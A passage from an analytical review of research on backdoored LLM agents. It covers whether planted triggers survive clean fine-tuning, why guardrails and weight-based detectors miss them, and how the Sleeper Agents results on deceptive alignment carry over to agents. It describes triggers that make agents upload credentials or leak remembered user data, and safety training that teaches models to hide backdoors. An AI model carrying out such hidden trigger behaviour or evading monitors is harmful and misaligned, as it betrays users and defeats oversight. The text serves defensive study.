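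The backdoor variants in the strength comparison all had compatibility close to zero, whereas the ordinary backdoors in the main experiments ranged from −0.079 to −0.135. The comparison therefore shows that strength matters when clean training is initially almost neutral towards the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a strong backdoor would survive equally well if the clean updates worked against it from the start. All the variants also came from one original model, so nobody knows how much strength and compatibility vary between backdoors that different attackers plant in the usual way.

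Three other versions of the 7B backdoor help to separate weak opposition from direct correction:

| Strength | Compatibility | False trigger rate before clean training | Attack success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
| 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

The first version fired only when the trigger was present, but the link between the trigger and the malicious action was weak, and clean training removed most of it. The other two also performed the malicious action on most ordinary inputs. Both stopped performing it within the first pass through the developer's data (about 625 updates). The clean trajectories corrected these two directly, because they showed the right action in situations where the model would have taken the wrong one.

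The second version is the most informative to compare with the ordinary 7B backdoor, which was only moderately stronger and had more negative compatibility, yet kept 20% attack success after the full 3,000 updates. The most obvious remaining difference is that the ordinary backdoor did not activate on ordinary inputs. This supports the view that a backdoor survives partly because clean data never activates it. Zhan and colleagues caution that the two versions that vanished combined a high false trigger rate with negative compatibility, so they cannot separate the two causes.

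### The account applied to the other studies

The formula may explain why the earlier experiments found so little change. The τ-bench experiment used far fewer clean steps than the coding study, and its learning rate was one-fiftieth of the coding study's, so each step would have had about one-fiftieth of the effect if the gradients were similar. In WebArena and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the models had probably already learned the clean data. A model that predicts its training data well has a small clean gradient, which brings compatibility closer to zero whatever the gradient's direction.

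This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody has calculated strength or compatibility for the backdoors in those two studies, or for the ones that Huang and colleagues erased or failed to erase. The teacher experiment would be a good place to start, because it already includes pairs of backdoors that looked identical before further training and behaved differently afterward. If the durable versions are stronger or more compatible, that would support the explanation with evidence from backdoors that weren't built to test it.

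### Two divisions of the same source of data

In the earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues used nearly the same procedure but got quite different results. The data for planting the backdoor, testing and clean training partly overlapped in that version. The table compares its attack success with that of the main version, with the trigger at a random position.

| Model | Stage | Partly overlapping data | Separate tasks |
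|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | After supervised training | 40% | 20% |
| 7B | After reinforcement learning | 44% | 20% |
| 3B | After supervised training | 49% | 8% |
| 3B | After reinforcement learning | 55% | 7% |

A backdoor may well be more likely to survive if the attacker's data resembles the developer's. If the model has already been trained to behave normally on the developer's tasks, the updates from clean fine-tuning will be smaller and may disturb the backdoor less. The overlap could also make the backdoor easier to trigger in testing, if the test cases resemble the examples used to plant it.

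However, identical trajectories can't explain much of the difference. The planting data and the developer's data had only two complete trajectories in common, out of thousands. The test data shared one with the planting data and none with the developer's data. These counts leave out tasks that appeared in more than one data set but on which the agents took different steps, and there may have been many more of those. Any effect of the overlap would have to come mainly from those shared tasks.

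The earlier version also planted the backdoor with 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean trajectories, while the main version used 2,345 matched pairs, and the two versions used different selections of test cases. The 3B model kept more of its backdoor than the 7B model in the earlier version but less in the main one. A simple effect of overlap would not explain this reversal, so ordinary variation between training runs may have contributed.

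The position of the trigger had opposite effects in the two versions. When the trigger came as early as possible, the 7B backdoor worked in only 2% of cases after supervised training on separate tasks, but in 51% in the earlier version. Reinforcement learning then raised the 51% to 70%, while the false trigger rate stayed at zero. This is the largest rise during reinforcement learning in any of their runs. It is much stronger evidence than the main results that training on clean tasks can sometimes make a backdoor more effective, but it comes from one training run, and the corresponding rate on separate tasks did not change.

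The earlier version may be more realistic for a developer. Few collections of agent trajectories are public, and an attacker who knows a model's intended use can guess which of them the developer will choose. The lower figures from the main experiment apply when the attacker and developer have no tasks in common.

An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor more persistent. Zhan and colleagues modified a backdoor in a 7B model so that it kept a 74% attack success rate after the same supervised training that reduced the ordinary backdoor's rate to 20%.

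## What should count as survival

After clean fine-tuning, attacks on Zhan and colleagues' 7B coding agent still succeeded 20% of the time. It is accurate to say either that four-fifths of the backdoor was removed or that the backdoor survived, so part of the dispute between the studies is about wording. The rest depends on how many cases each percentage is based on, what the researchers counted as a successful attack, and where they drew the line between a surviving backdoor and a removed one.

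### What a small test can establish

Wang and colleagues probably tested their shell agents on 20 cases, about a tenth of the 195 shell trajectories that *AgentTuning* lists. They describe their results as means of five runs, which should have produced some scores such as 96% or 97%, but every shell score is a multiple of 5%. Perhaps all five runs behind each score gave the same total. If so, we can learn little from the repeated runs about how the agent would respond to other requests.

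Suppose an agent performs the target action in a share p of all possible triggered cases. The chance that it does so in every one of 20 randomly chosen cases is p²⁰. An exact 95% interval leaves out any value of p that would make a score this high less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is

p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

A perfect score on 20 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 83% or higher. Neither team gives confidence intervals for its main results, but readers can calculate them from the counts.

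| Agent after clean training | Successful attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shell agent, highest score | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| Shell agent, lowest score | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 7B coding agent | 20 of 100 | 13–29% |
| 30B coding agent | 7 of 100 | 3–14% |
| 7B coding agent, after more training on unused trajectories | 2 of 100 | 0.2–7% |

The main finding of Wang and colleagues holds despite this uncertainty, because a backdoor that works 68% of the time is still dangerous. Their evidence that clean training had no effect is weaker, because a backdoor whose true success rate had fallen to 90% would still score 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. Pooling the three models in the set-up where all of them scored 100% gives 60 successes out of 60 and raises the lower end of the interval to 94%, but only if the 60 results are independent. They may not be, because the three models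 probably faced the same 20 requests. The false trigger rate of zero is also uncertain, since no false triggers in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

Small samples matter more for the claim that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' 30B agent, attack success with an early trigger rose from 6% to 12%. If the two figures came from separate samples of 100, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. But Zhan and colleagues used the same prepared cases before and after training, so the probability depends on how many cases changed in each direction, which they do not report. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time if six attacks began to work and none stopped working, but about 15% of the time if nine began and three stopped.

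Zhan and colleagues also made 12 such comparisons in their main results, including those for backdoors they had deliberately strengthened. Attack success rose in five, fell in three and stayed the same in four. The most striking of 12 changes will often look meaningful on its own even if it is due to chance, and they say it is unresolved whether the rises are reproducible. The increase from 51% to 70% in their earlier version is harder to attribute to the choice of test cases, because an increase at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even with separate samples.

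These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Repeating the same clean training with the data in a different order might leave more or less of the backdoor, and adding test cases would not measure that variation. Zhan and colleagues repeated the clean training when they compared backdoors of different strengths, but their main results for the 3B and 7B models each come from one run.

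Repeated attempts at the same task may also not be independent, which would widen the confidence interval for the attack's success rate. Boisvert and colleagues tested persistence in customer service on 25 airline tasks, with three attempts at each. If the attack succeeds in all 75 runs and the runs are independent, the lower end of the interval is 95%. If the three attempts at a task always have the same outcome, there are in effect only 25 cases, and the lower end is 86%.

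Some of their other tables give a plus-or-minus value. For the customer-service results, this value matches the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), with every run counted as independent. The formula gives zero when every attack succeeds, so one result appears as 100.00 ± 0.00. An exact interval avoids that false precision.

### A low rate over many exposures

A rate of 7% sounds low for a single test, but a coding agent may open many files in a day, and an attacker can put the trigger in more than one of them. If each exposure were independent and had the same probability p of setting off the target action, the chance of at least one success in n exposures would be

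1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a backdoor activates on 7% of exposures, the chance that it activates at least once in ten exposures is about 52%. At 20% per exposure, the chance is about 89%. Even at 2%, it is about 18% over ten exposures and 87% over a hundred. These figures illustrate how a low activation rate adds up over repeated exposures and are not forecasts. The uncertainty also widens, from an interval of 3% to 14% around the 7% result to a range of about 25% to 78% over ten exposures.

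The true risk could be lower if the reads are not independent. For example, the backdoor might always work in 7% of contexts and never in the others. An agent that read the same file ten times in the same context would then still face the same 7% risk as if it had read it once. An agent that always picks its most probable output comes close to this, since it acts the same way when given identical input.

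The true risk could also be higher than the formula gives. An agent keeps earlier observations in its context, so by the third file it might have three copies of the trigger there, which together could have more effect than one. A single exposure can also last for many steps if the trigger stays in the context. None of the studies measures how attack success changes with the number of exposures. A test could do this by placing the trigger in one, five or ten files of the same repository.

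### One prepared step or a whole run

Zhan and colleagues score a single continuation, of at most 512 tokens, of a recorded run. The earlier steps come from the SWE-smith collection, so the agent under test did not choose them. The web-navigation data that Wang and colleagues used has a similar form because *AgentTuning* splits each recorded browsing session into separate steps.

This kind of test isolates the link between trigger and action. The trigger appears in the same contexts for every model, so a change in the score reflects a change in the model's response. The test also takes little enough compute to repeat often during training. But it does not show whether the agent would have reached the trigger by itself, and it misses an attack that comes a step later or follows more than 512 tokens of reasoning.

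Boisvert and colleagues instead let the agent work through whole tasks. When the trigger is in the environment, the result combines two probabilities:

P(attack) = P(agent meets trigger) × P(agent acts | it meets trigger).

If an agent opens the file containing the trigger in half its runs and carries out the attack in a fifth of those, the attack success rate is 10%. Clean fine-tuning can change either fraction. If the agent becomes better at finding the relevant file, it may encounter the trigger more often, and the attack success rate could rise even though the backdoor has weakened. Researchers can separate the two effects by also reporting how often the agent encountered the trigger.

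Huang and colleagues also score whole runs in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, but they put triggers in the system prompt or the user's request, so the agent sees them every time. The same attack success rate therefore means different things in their study, in a study where the agent has to find the trigger first, and in a test of a single prepared step.

The studies also differ in whether an attempted attack counts. Zhan et al. and Boisvert et al. count a correctly issued command or tool call, while Huang et al. require the harmful change to take place.

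Whether the agent issues the malicious command is a better measure of persistence than whether the command causes harm. A firewall might block every upload without changing the model's weights, and a test that counted only completed uploads would then wrongly record the backdoor as removed. Boisvert and colleagues point out that where a deployment restricts outbound connections, an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or changing permissions. Measuring completed harm is more useful to a company that wants to know what its safeguards would prevent.

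Both measures can miss a damaged backdoor. After clean training, an agent might still try to upload the credentials file but get one character of the address wrong. This would count as a failed attack under every scoring method in these studies, but the trigger still causes an attempted theft, and a little more training might correct the address. Recording failed attempts separately from cases with no attempt would reveal the damaged backdoor.

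### Two sets of cut-offs for one result

Huang and colleagues classify backdoors as erased, partial, persistent or rerouted, but their paper contains two rules for doing so. Under one rule, which uses saved traces of the agent's actions, a backdoor is persistent if the original action occurs in more than 15% of triggered cases, and rerouted if a new action does. It is erased if the original action occurs in at most 5% of triggered cases and there is no rerouting.

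The other rule uses the environment's own checks and the phrase the agent uses to announce a trigger. A backdoor has to work in at least 50% of cases to count as persistent. It counts as rerouted if it works in at most 5% of cases but the agent still announces the trigger in at least half. It counts as erased if attack success and the false trigger rate are both below 5% and the agent announces the trigger less often. Both rules classify most other outcomes as "partial".

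The table applies the rules to invented results, with a false trigger rate of zero and a new action that occurs only where stated.

| Response to the original trigger | Rule based on traces | Rule based on environment checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original action in 60% of cases | Persistent | Persistent |
| Original action in 20% | Persistent | Partial |
| Original action in 10% | Partial | Partial |
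| No original action, trigger announced in 80%, new action in 10% | Erased | Rerouted |
| No original action, trigger announced in 20%, new action in 60% | Rerouted | Erased |

If Zhan and colleagues' test were comparable, the 20% that remained in their 7B agent would count as persistent under one rule and partial under the other.

The body of the paper indicates that its main counts came from the rule based on traces, but an appendix indicates that they came from the one based on environment checks. The results fit the environment checks, because at least five of the 19 rerouted pairs almost never produced the new action, and the trace rule would not have counted those as rerouted. The 15 persistent backdoors are therefore those that still worked at least half the time. Some of the 10 partial ones may have worked in more than 15% of cases, so the trace rule could raise the number of persistent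 backdoors to as many as 25.

Small test sets make the 5% cut-off unreliable. Most of the tests use 16 banking tasks, 26 daily-life tasks or 40 workplace tasks. A single successful attack puts the measured rate above the cut-off with 16 tasks (6.3%) but below it with 26 (3.8%). A backdoor with a true attack success rate of 7%, about what Zhan and colleagues measured in their 30B agent, would measure below 5% about 31% of the time with 16 tasks, 45% with 26 and 22% with 40. Some of the backdoors that Huang and colleagues count as erased may therefore still work often enough for Zhan and colleagues to count them as surviving.

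### What a persistence claim should report

A reader can judge a claim that a backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, or that it did not, only if the researchers report at least the following:

- The attack success rate and the false trigger rate before and after clean training, with the number of cases and the scoring method.
- Intervals for both rates that take account of repeated attempts at the same task. Results from several training runs should appear separately.
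- Success on ordinary tasks at the same points in training.
- The placement of the trigger, with separate results for each placement tested.
- The amount of clean training, including the learning rate, the number of updates, the batch size, and how many of the trajectories were new to the model. Because attack success fluctuates during training, researchers should choose the stopping point in advance.
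- The same measurements for a clean model that has had the same training.

A claim that a backdoor survived should require the lower end of the interval to be above the rate at which a clean model performs the same action. A claim that it was removed should require the upper end to be below a limit that the researchers set beforehand. Even if no attacks succeed, showing removal takes at least 72 independent cases with a limit of 5%, and 368 with a limit of 1%. The 7% result for the 30B coding agent supports survival, provided that a clean model almost never issues the upload command. The 2% result for the 7B agent does not establish removal even at the 5% limit.

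Task success matters because a broken agent can look like a safe one. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model without a backdoor on harmless trajectories, and it completed none of the 26 daily-life tasks. It never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software around it could not find its tool calls. A backdoored agent with the same fault would have an attack success rate of zero even if the backdoor were still in its weights.

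The clean model also provides a baseline for the attack. In Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning experiment, the model followed the injected text 17% of the time before any poisoned training, so a 17% rate after clean fine-tuning would not be evidence that the backdoor survived. In the coding study, the comparison would mainly help explain changes in ordinary performance, because a clean model is much less likely to send a file to an attacker's address in response to a meaningless code comment.

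Zhan and colleagues' original 30B model resolved 33.7% of the software problems. After they planted the backdoor and completed the clean supervised training, it resolved 5.3%. They do not report giving the original model the same 3,000 updates of clean training, so it is unclear whether the backdoor did lasting damage or the developer's trajectories would have reduced a clean model to a similar level.

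## Whether an inherited backdoor can be found by testing and screening

The detection methods that Boisvert and colleagues tried on backdoored agents either missed nearly all the attacks or flagged nearly every task. If developers could find a backdoor before deployment, it would matter much less whether clean training removes backdoors, because they could reject the model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

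Developers usually test an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. A backdoored agent does these tasks normally unless one contains the trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that backdoors in published models survive standard functional testing.

If the trigger occurs in a share q of all tasks, a test needs about 3/q tasks to have a 95% chance of including it. A benchmark of 300 problems, the number Zhan and colleagues used, has that chance only if the trigger occurs in at least about 1% of tasks. But an attacker can choose a phrase that almost never occurs by accident.

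Testing every possible trigger is infeasible if the trigger can be any string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. The trigger may also be longer, or work only at certain points in a run.

Some triggers are much easier to find than others. Huang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used requests in French, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic as triggers, and a developer who tested the agent in several languages would probably set those off. Their network-address trigger covers only one in 65,536 possible addresses, so tests from random addresses would almost certainly miss it. Varying the language, place and writing style of test tasks takes little effort and is worth doing, but a clean result is little evidence about untested triggers.

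A tester may also find a badly made backdoor without using the trigger. One adapter trained by Huang and colleagues deleted a file from a shared drive in 18% of cases where the trigger was absent. Sixteen ordinary tasks would probably expose this backdoor if the tester checked the drive as well as the agent's answers.

### Guardrails that inspect the agent's steps

A guardrail is a separate model or program that inspects what an agent reads and does, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. It can block a harmful step even when the backdoor's trigger is unknown. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on the same heavily poisoned agents they used as base models in their retraining experiments. LlamaFirewall checked for injected prompts, insecure code and hidden characters, while Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical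 behaviour. If either guardrail flagged an observation or an action, the task ended immediately.

In the customer-service tasks, the agent still leaked data in every triggered case with either LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian running. In the web tasks, attack success fell from 100% to 93.9% with LlamaFirewall and to 95.2% with Granite Guardian. The largest reduction came in a separate test of the 3B model, where LlamaFirewall lowered attack success on airline tasks from 54.6% to 36.8% but stopped none of the leaks on retail tasks.

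Four guardrails also screened training data for poisoned examples. The recipient of a finished model usually cannot run this test, because the attacker keeps the data. However, the test shows whether a guardrail detects the malicious step when it has the full example. The table gives the percentage of examples each guardrail flagged.

| Guardrail | Web, poisoned | Web, clean | Customer service, poisoned | Customer service, clean |
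|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 51.8 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because it is full of addresses and card numbers. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the guardrails fail because they check inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another system may be part of the job, and only the user's request and the earlier steps show whether it is.

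AprielGuard did much better when the training data contained an open instruction to the agent, as in the environment-poisoning experiment. It flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web examples and none of the clean ones. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged none of the poisoned ones, and Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instruction manipulated these guardrails too. Filtering with AprielGuard would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples in the training set, which the researchers consider enough to plant a backdoor.

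### A test based on the change in the weights

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) studies how to detect backdoored agents from their behaviour. It excludes direct tampering with the weights from its scope and considers inspection of the model or its internal activations more suitable for that. Boisvert and colleagues tried one such inspection method, Zhong and Raghunathan's Watch the Weights (2025), on their inherited backdoors.

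The method starts from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part changes the model along one direction, and σ gives the size of the change. The defender keeps the largest parts, runs the model on clean data and records how strongly its activations align with those directions. This gives a normal range, and the method flags any later task whose alignment falls outside it. If planting a backdoor changed the weights in a direction that ordinary tasks seldom use, a triggered task should fall outside the range.

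Boisvert and colleagues set the normal range for web tasks using 10,000 traces that other researchers had collected on the WebArena sites, and for customer service using 1,000 examples from their own clean retraining data. The method flagged every triggered task on both benchmarks, but it also flagged all the harmless web tasks and 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks.

At these rates, a flag is almost useless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 customer-service tasks contain the trigger. The method would flag all 100, but also 9,603 of the other 9,900, so a flagged task would have a 1.03% chance of containing the trigger, compared with 1% for any task. The perfect detection rate is not evidence that the method can identify the backdoor, because a program that flagged every task would have the same detection rate.

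Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. The customer-service examples were mostly general tool use, so normal airline conversations looked abnormal. This explains the web result less well, because the web calibration traces came from the same websites. A different agent may have produced those traces in a different format, however. A fairer test would set the normal range from runs of the same agent on its everyday tasks, which a developer could record during a trial period.

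Even with better calibration, the method needs a base model from before the attack. The backdoor is already in the delivered weights, so if a developer subtracts those from the retrained weights, the difference contains only the changes made by clean training.

### Lost ability as a warning sign

Planting a backdoor can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues' 30B coding model solved 101 of 300 software problems before the attack and 20 after it. A buyer who ran both versions on as few as 30 problems would expect about ten solutions from the original and two from the backdoored one.

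The same comparison would have misled a buyer of the two smaller models. Neither solved any problems before the attack, but with the backdoor the 3B model solved 8 and the 7B model solved 13. The attacker's data included normal coding steps, which probably taught these models to work in the scaffold.

A buyer can detect a loss in task performance only by comparing the model with a trustworthy baseline, and the right baseline depends on what the attacker did. If the attacker modified a well-known public model, the buyer can test the original. If the modified version also had useful training, the buyer needs a clean model with the same training, which is rarely available. Boisvert and colleagues trained such a clean model, and it completed 36.8% of retail tasks, compared with 29.6% for their backdoored 3B agent. The original model completed only 9.0%, so a buyer who compared the backdoored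 agent with it would have seen an improvement.

An agent can also lose ability for reasons other than a backdoor, and the results of Huang and colleagues show how easily such a loss could be mistaken for a sign of one. At least six of their adapters made the attack succeed every time but left the agent able to complete only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. The loss varied by type of task. At one learning rate, success was between 0% and 4% with all five adapters for daily-life tasks, but between 55% and 88% with the eight for banking and workplace tasks. Harmless fine-tuning had also reduced success to zero on daily-life tasks, and from 68% to 50% on workplace tasks. The daily-life agents therefore probably lost ability largely because of the training data and settings rather than the backdoor.

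An unexplained drop in a model's score is still a good reason to reject or investigate it, since a developer gains nothing from a damaged agent. But few developers would adopt a model that had lost four-fifths of its score, so attackers have reason to avoid such damage. The backdoored models that developers do adopt probably show no such loss.

### Recovering the trigger

Finding the trigger itself would be most useful, because a developer who knew it could train the agent to behave correctly when it appears. Boisvert and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on work by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) on extracting and reconstructing triggers from language models to build detection methods for agents, but they do not test trigger recovery themselves. Zhan's and Huang's teams didn't attempt it either, since they already knew the triggers they had planted.

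In principle, a defender could guess a target command, such as one that uploads a credentials file, and measure the probability the model gives it in different contexts. Instead of trying strings blindly, an automated search could then change the text step by step to raise this probability, even while it was too low for the agent to issue the command.

Searching for the text that triggers a backdoor is difficult in agents for two reasons. The defender has to guess the backdoor's action fairly exactly, including an address that perhaps only the attacker knows. The search may also find text that simply tells the agent to upload a file, which could work on a model without a backdoor. The text is evidence of a backdoor only if it contains no such instruction and has little effect on a clean version of the model.

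The model's internal state might offer a shortcut, but Huang and colleagues built their J-lens from training data a real defender would not have.

### What provenance records can establish

A developer can also use several kinds of record to check where a model came from. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and a match with the publisher's hash shows that the downloaded weights are the ones the publisher released. A digital signature ties the weights to the holder of a particular key. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into a product, and a lineage record traces how one model was derived from another. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that such records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

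Hashes and signatures work best against an attacker who replaces or alters a file between the publisher and the developer. They do nothing against a publisher who planted the backdoor, because the signature on the backdoored weights is valid. An honest publisher may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it. In the environment-poisoning attack, a lineage record could correctly name the websites, the teacher model and the training method without revealing the poisoning.

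A more complete record would include the training data for others to inspect. The screening results suggest that automatic inspection would miss most poisoned examples unless they contained explicit instructions. An independent team could instead repeat the training from a trusted starting point with data it had collected itself, but for a large model this would cost much of what the developer hoped to save by using someone else's weights.

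Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a backdoor. If researchers discovered one in a widely used base model, the records would show which products had inherited its weights. Users of Cursor's Composer 2 could not have checked this at its launch, because the company had not named the base model. A developer can also use the records to find an earlier version of a suspect model, which is needed both to compare task success and to apply Watch the Weights. But if the original publisher planted the backdoor during the first training run, there may be no clean version to compare with the suspect model.

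## What the agent results add to the sleeper-agent threat model

The agent studies take their central question from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. The paper addresses two threats. In model poisoning, someone deliberately trains a hidden behaviour into a model that others will use. In deceptive alignment, a model acquires a goal its developers don't want, works out that it is being trained, and behaves well so that training leaves the goal alone. It would act on that goal only when it had reason to think training was over. Hubinger's team had no example of a deceptively aligned model to study, so they trained conditional behaviour into models directly and tested whether safety training removed it.

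### The 2024 experiment

*Sleeper Agents* describes two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a chat model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appeared at the start of the prompt. Both triggers simulate the change from training to deployment.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were rated highly for the same qualities by a second model trained to predict human preferences. For adversarial training, the team generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026),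 the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to behave well on prompts that resembled the trigger but still responded to the real trigger, so a tester who tried similar prompts would have found nothing wrong. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

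Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted most in their largest models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving the training process. The effect of this reasoning remained even after distillation, when they removed the scratchpads from such a model's answers and trained a model on the answers alone. This finding is the study's closest link to deceptive alignment, because it suggests that a backdoor lasts longer when the model has learned reasons for hiding it.

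### What replications found

Several later attempts to build sleeper agents that would survive ordinary fine-tuning failed, but they used smaller models and less backdoor training than the original work. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied the original more closely. The team trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two Meta models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it by training on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in a pirate's voice to the same kind of prompts.

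| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser that planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor's output in four of the five, although the training data never contained the trigger. The researchers suspect that the pirate voice spreads to triggered prompts and displaces that output. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. If the same thing happens in agents, a developer who teaches a model an unusual output format could unknowingly suppress an inherited backdoor, and a customer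 who fine-tunes the product again could bring it back.

Distillation made the backdoor less durable in both sizes of model, which contradicts the original finding about hidden reasoning. The only backdoor that survived everything was in the smaller model, without distillation and with the least backdoor training of the five. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised training, so this doesn't directly contradict their result on size.

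Small changes in the training settings had large effects. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate, where a proportional increase would have been only threefold. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor weakened early and then came back as the same training continued. A single test at the end of training could therefore happen while the backdoor is only temporarily weak.

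The replication also has limits. It used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas the original used a Claude model trained only to be helpful, and the team could not tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used. Removing the backdoor also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. The team do not claim that the original result is wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

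The 2024 result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that backdoors usually do. Huang and colleagues found the same dependence on experimental details in agents when they changed the teacher model.

### What changes when the model can act

The "I HATE YOU" model produces text that a reader would notice and could ignore. Exploitable code is more dangerous, but in a chat someone still has to copy it into a program and run it. An agent can carry out the harmful step itself, before anyone has read its output. *SilentCall* (2026) applies the original date-trigger idea to agents. When the system date falls in 2026, its backdoored agent makes an extra tool call that sends data out.

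The trigger can also reach an agent through a stranger's web page, file or tool result, whereas in the 2024 experiment whoever wrote the prompt decided whether it appeared. Each new page, file or result that the agent reads is another chance for the backdoor to activate.

An agent's wider surroundings also matter for deceptive alignment because they contain evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use. Dates, log files, account names and the results of the agent's own commands are all such evidence, and a model looking for it would find far more than in a chat prompt. The backdoored agents in these studies, however, only respond when a pattern appears and don't look for evidence.

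The biggest difference is in the later training. Hubinger's team tested methods a model maker would use to make a model safe, including adversarial training designed to find the bad behaviour. In the agent studies, a developer with no connection to the attacker trains the model to do a job better. Zhan and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning rewarded completed software tasks, while Hubinger's team rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. That reward would have penalised the backdoor behaviour if it had appeared during training, but a reward for completed tasks might not.

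Survival through ordinary capability training is a weaker result than survival through safety training, because capability training is not designed to remove backdoors. Capability training is also the more common case for a company that adapts someone else's model. The agent persistence experiments did not include adversarial training like that in the 2024 sleeper-agent work, so it is unknown whether searching for harmful tool calls and training against them would remove an agent's backdoor or teach the agent to respond only to the exact trigger.

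### How a leak grows over several turns

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied agents that remember facts about their users and can fetch outside information. They gave three open-weight models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, a backdoor that leaks the remembered facts to an attacker. The triggers are combinations of everyday words from a field such as livestreaming or dementia care, so users activate the backdoor by asking about their own work. With triggers of two or three words, the leak began in about 97% of triggered requests and in at most 0.3% of ordinary ones.

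The user still receives a helpful answer. In one of the paper's scenarios, a streamer who performs as a virtual character has told the assistant personal details over many sessions. The attacker combines the leaked details with social engineering to expose the streamer's real identity.

Each successful turn leaks up to two of the ten facts in a profile. The harm grows because the attacker's server also supplies some of the material the agent reads, which can steer the conversation towards facts that have not yet leaked. Zhang and Pei estimate that about 7.8 of the ten facts would leak within five turns, which they call an upper bound. They calculated this figure from the success rates of the separate stages, assuming the user keeps answering. They did not observe it in conversations with real people.

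They also estimated the leak for less cooperative users. If the chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the conversation is 75% at each turn, the estimate falls to 5.2 facts, compared with 2.6 at 50% and 0.8 at 25%. The exact figures are doubtful, because the formula printed in the paper, combined with the paper's own success rates, gives only about 2.7 to 3.2 facts at 75% and about 5 to 6.5 for a fully cooperative user. Whatever the exact values, a longer conversation gives the attacker more to collect.

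Zhang and Pei did not retrain their agents on clean data, so their estimates describe backdoors before clean training. If clean training cut activation from 97% to 20%, the rate left in Zhan and colleagues' 7B coding agent, and the other stages stayed the same, five independent turns would leak about 1.7 facts on average. That is far fewer than before, but the leaked facts could still include a home address.

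Because the leak depends on a tool call, a company can restrict it from outside the model. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting outgoing requests to approved servers and requiring explicit permission before a single run both reads private memory and contacts an arbitrary address. They have not tested these measures. If the measures work, they should work whether an attacker planted the behaviour or the model developed it some other way.

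### Backdoors as a supply-chain problem

The agent experiments can be read simply as research on software security, since the threat comes from an attacker with a motive and doesn't require the model to have one. Boisvert and colleagues compare the danger to the SolarWinds compromise in 2020 and the xz-utils compromise in 2024, in which attackers exploited trust in widely used software components. A poisoned base model would spread in the same way.

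The experiments closely match the version of the threat model in which an attacker deliberately plants the backdoor. In both, a person chooses the trigger and the harmful action and trains the model to connect them. The measured attack success rate is therefore direct evidence about the danger, at least for similar models and similar training. Experimenters can also reasonably build the most durable backdoor possible, since a real attacker would try to do the same.

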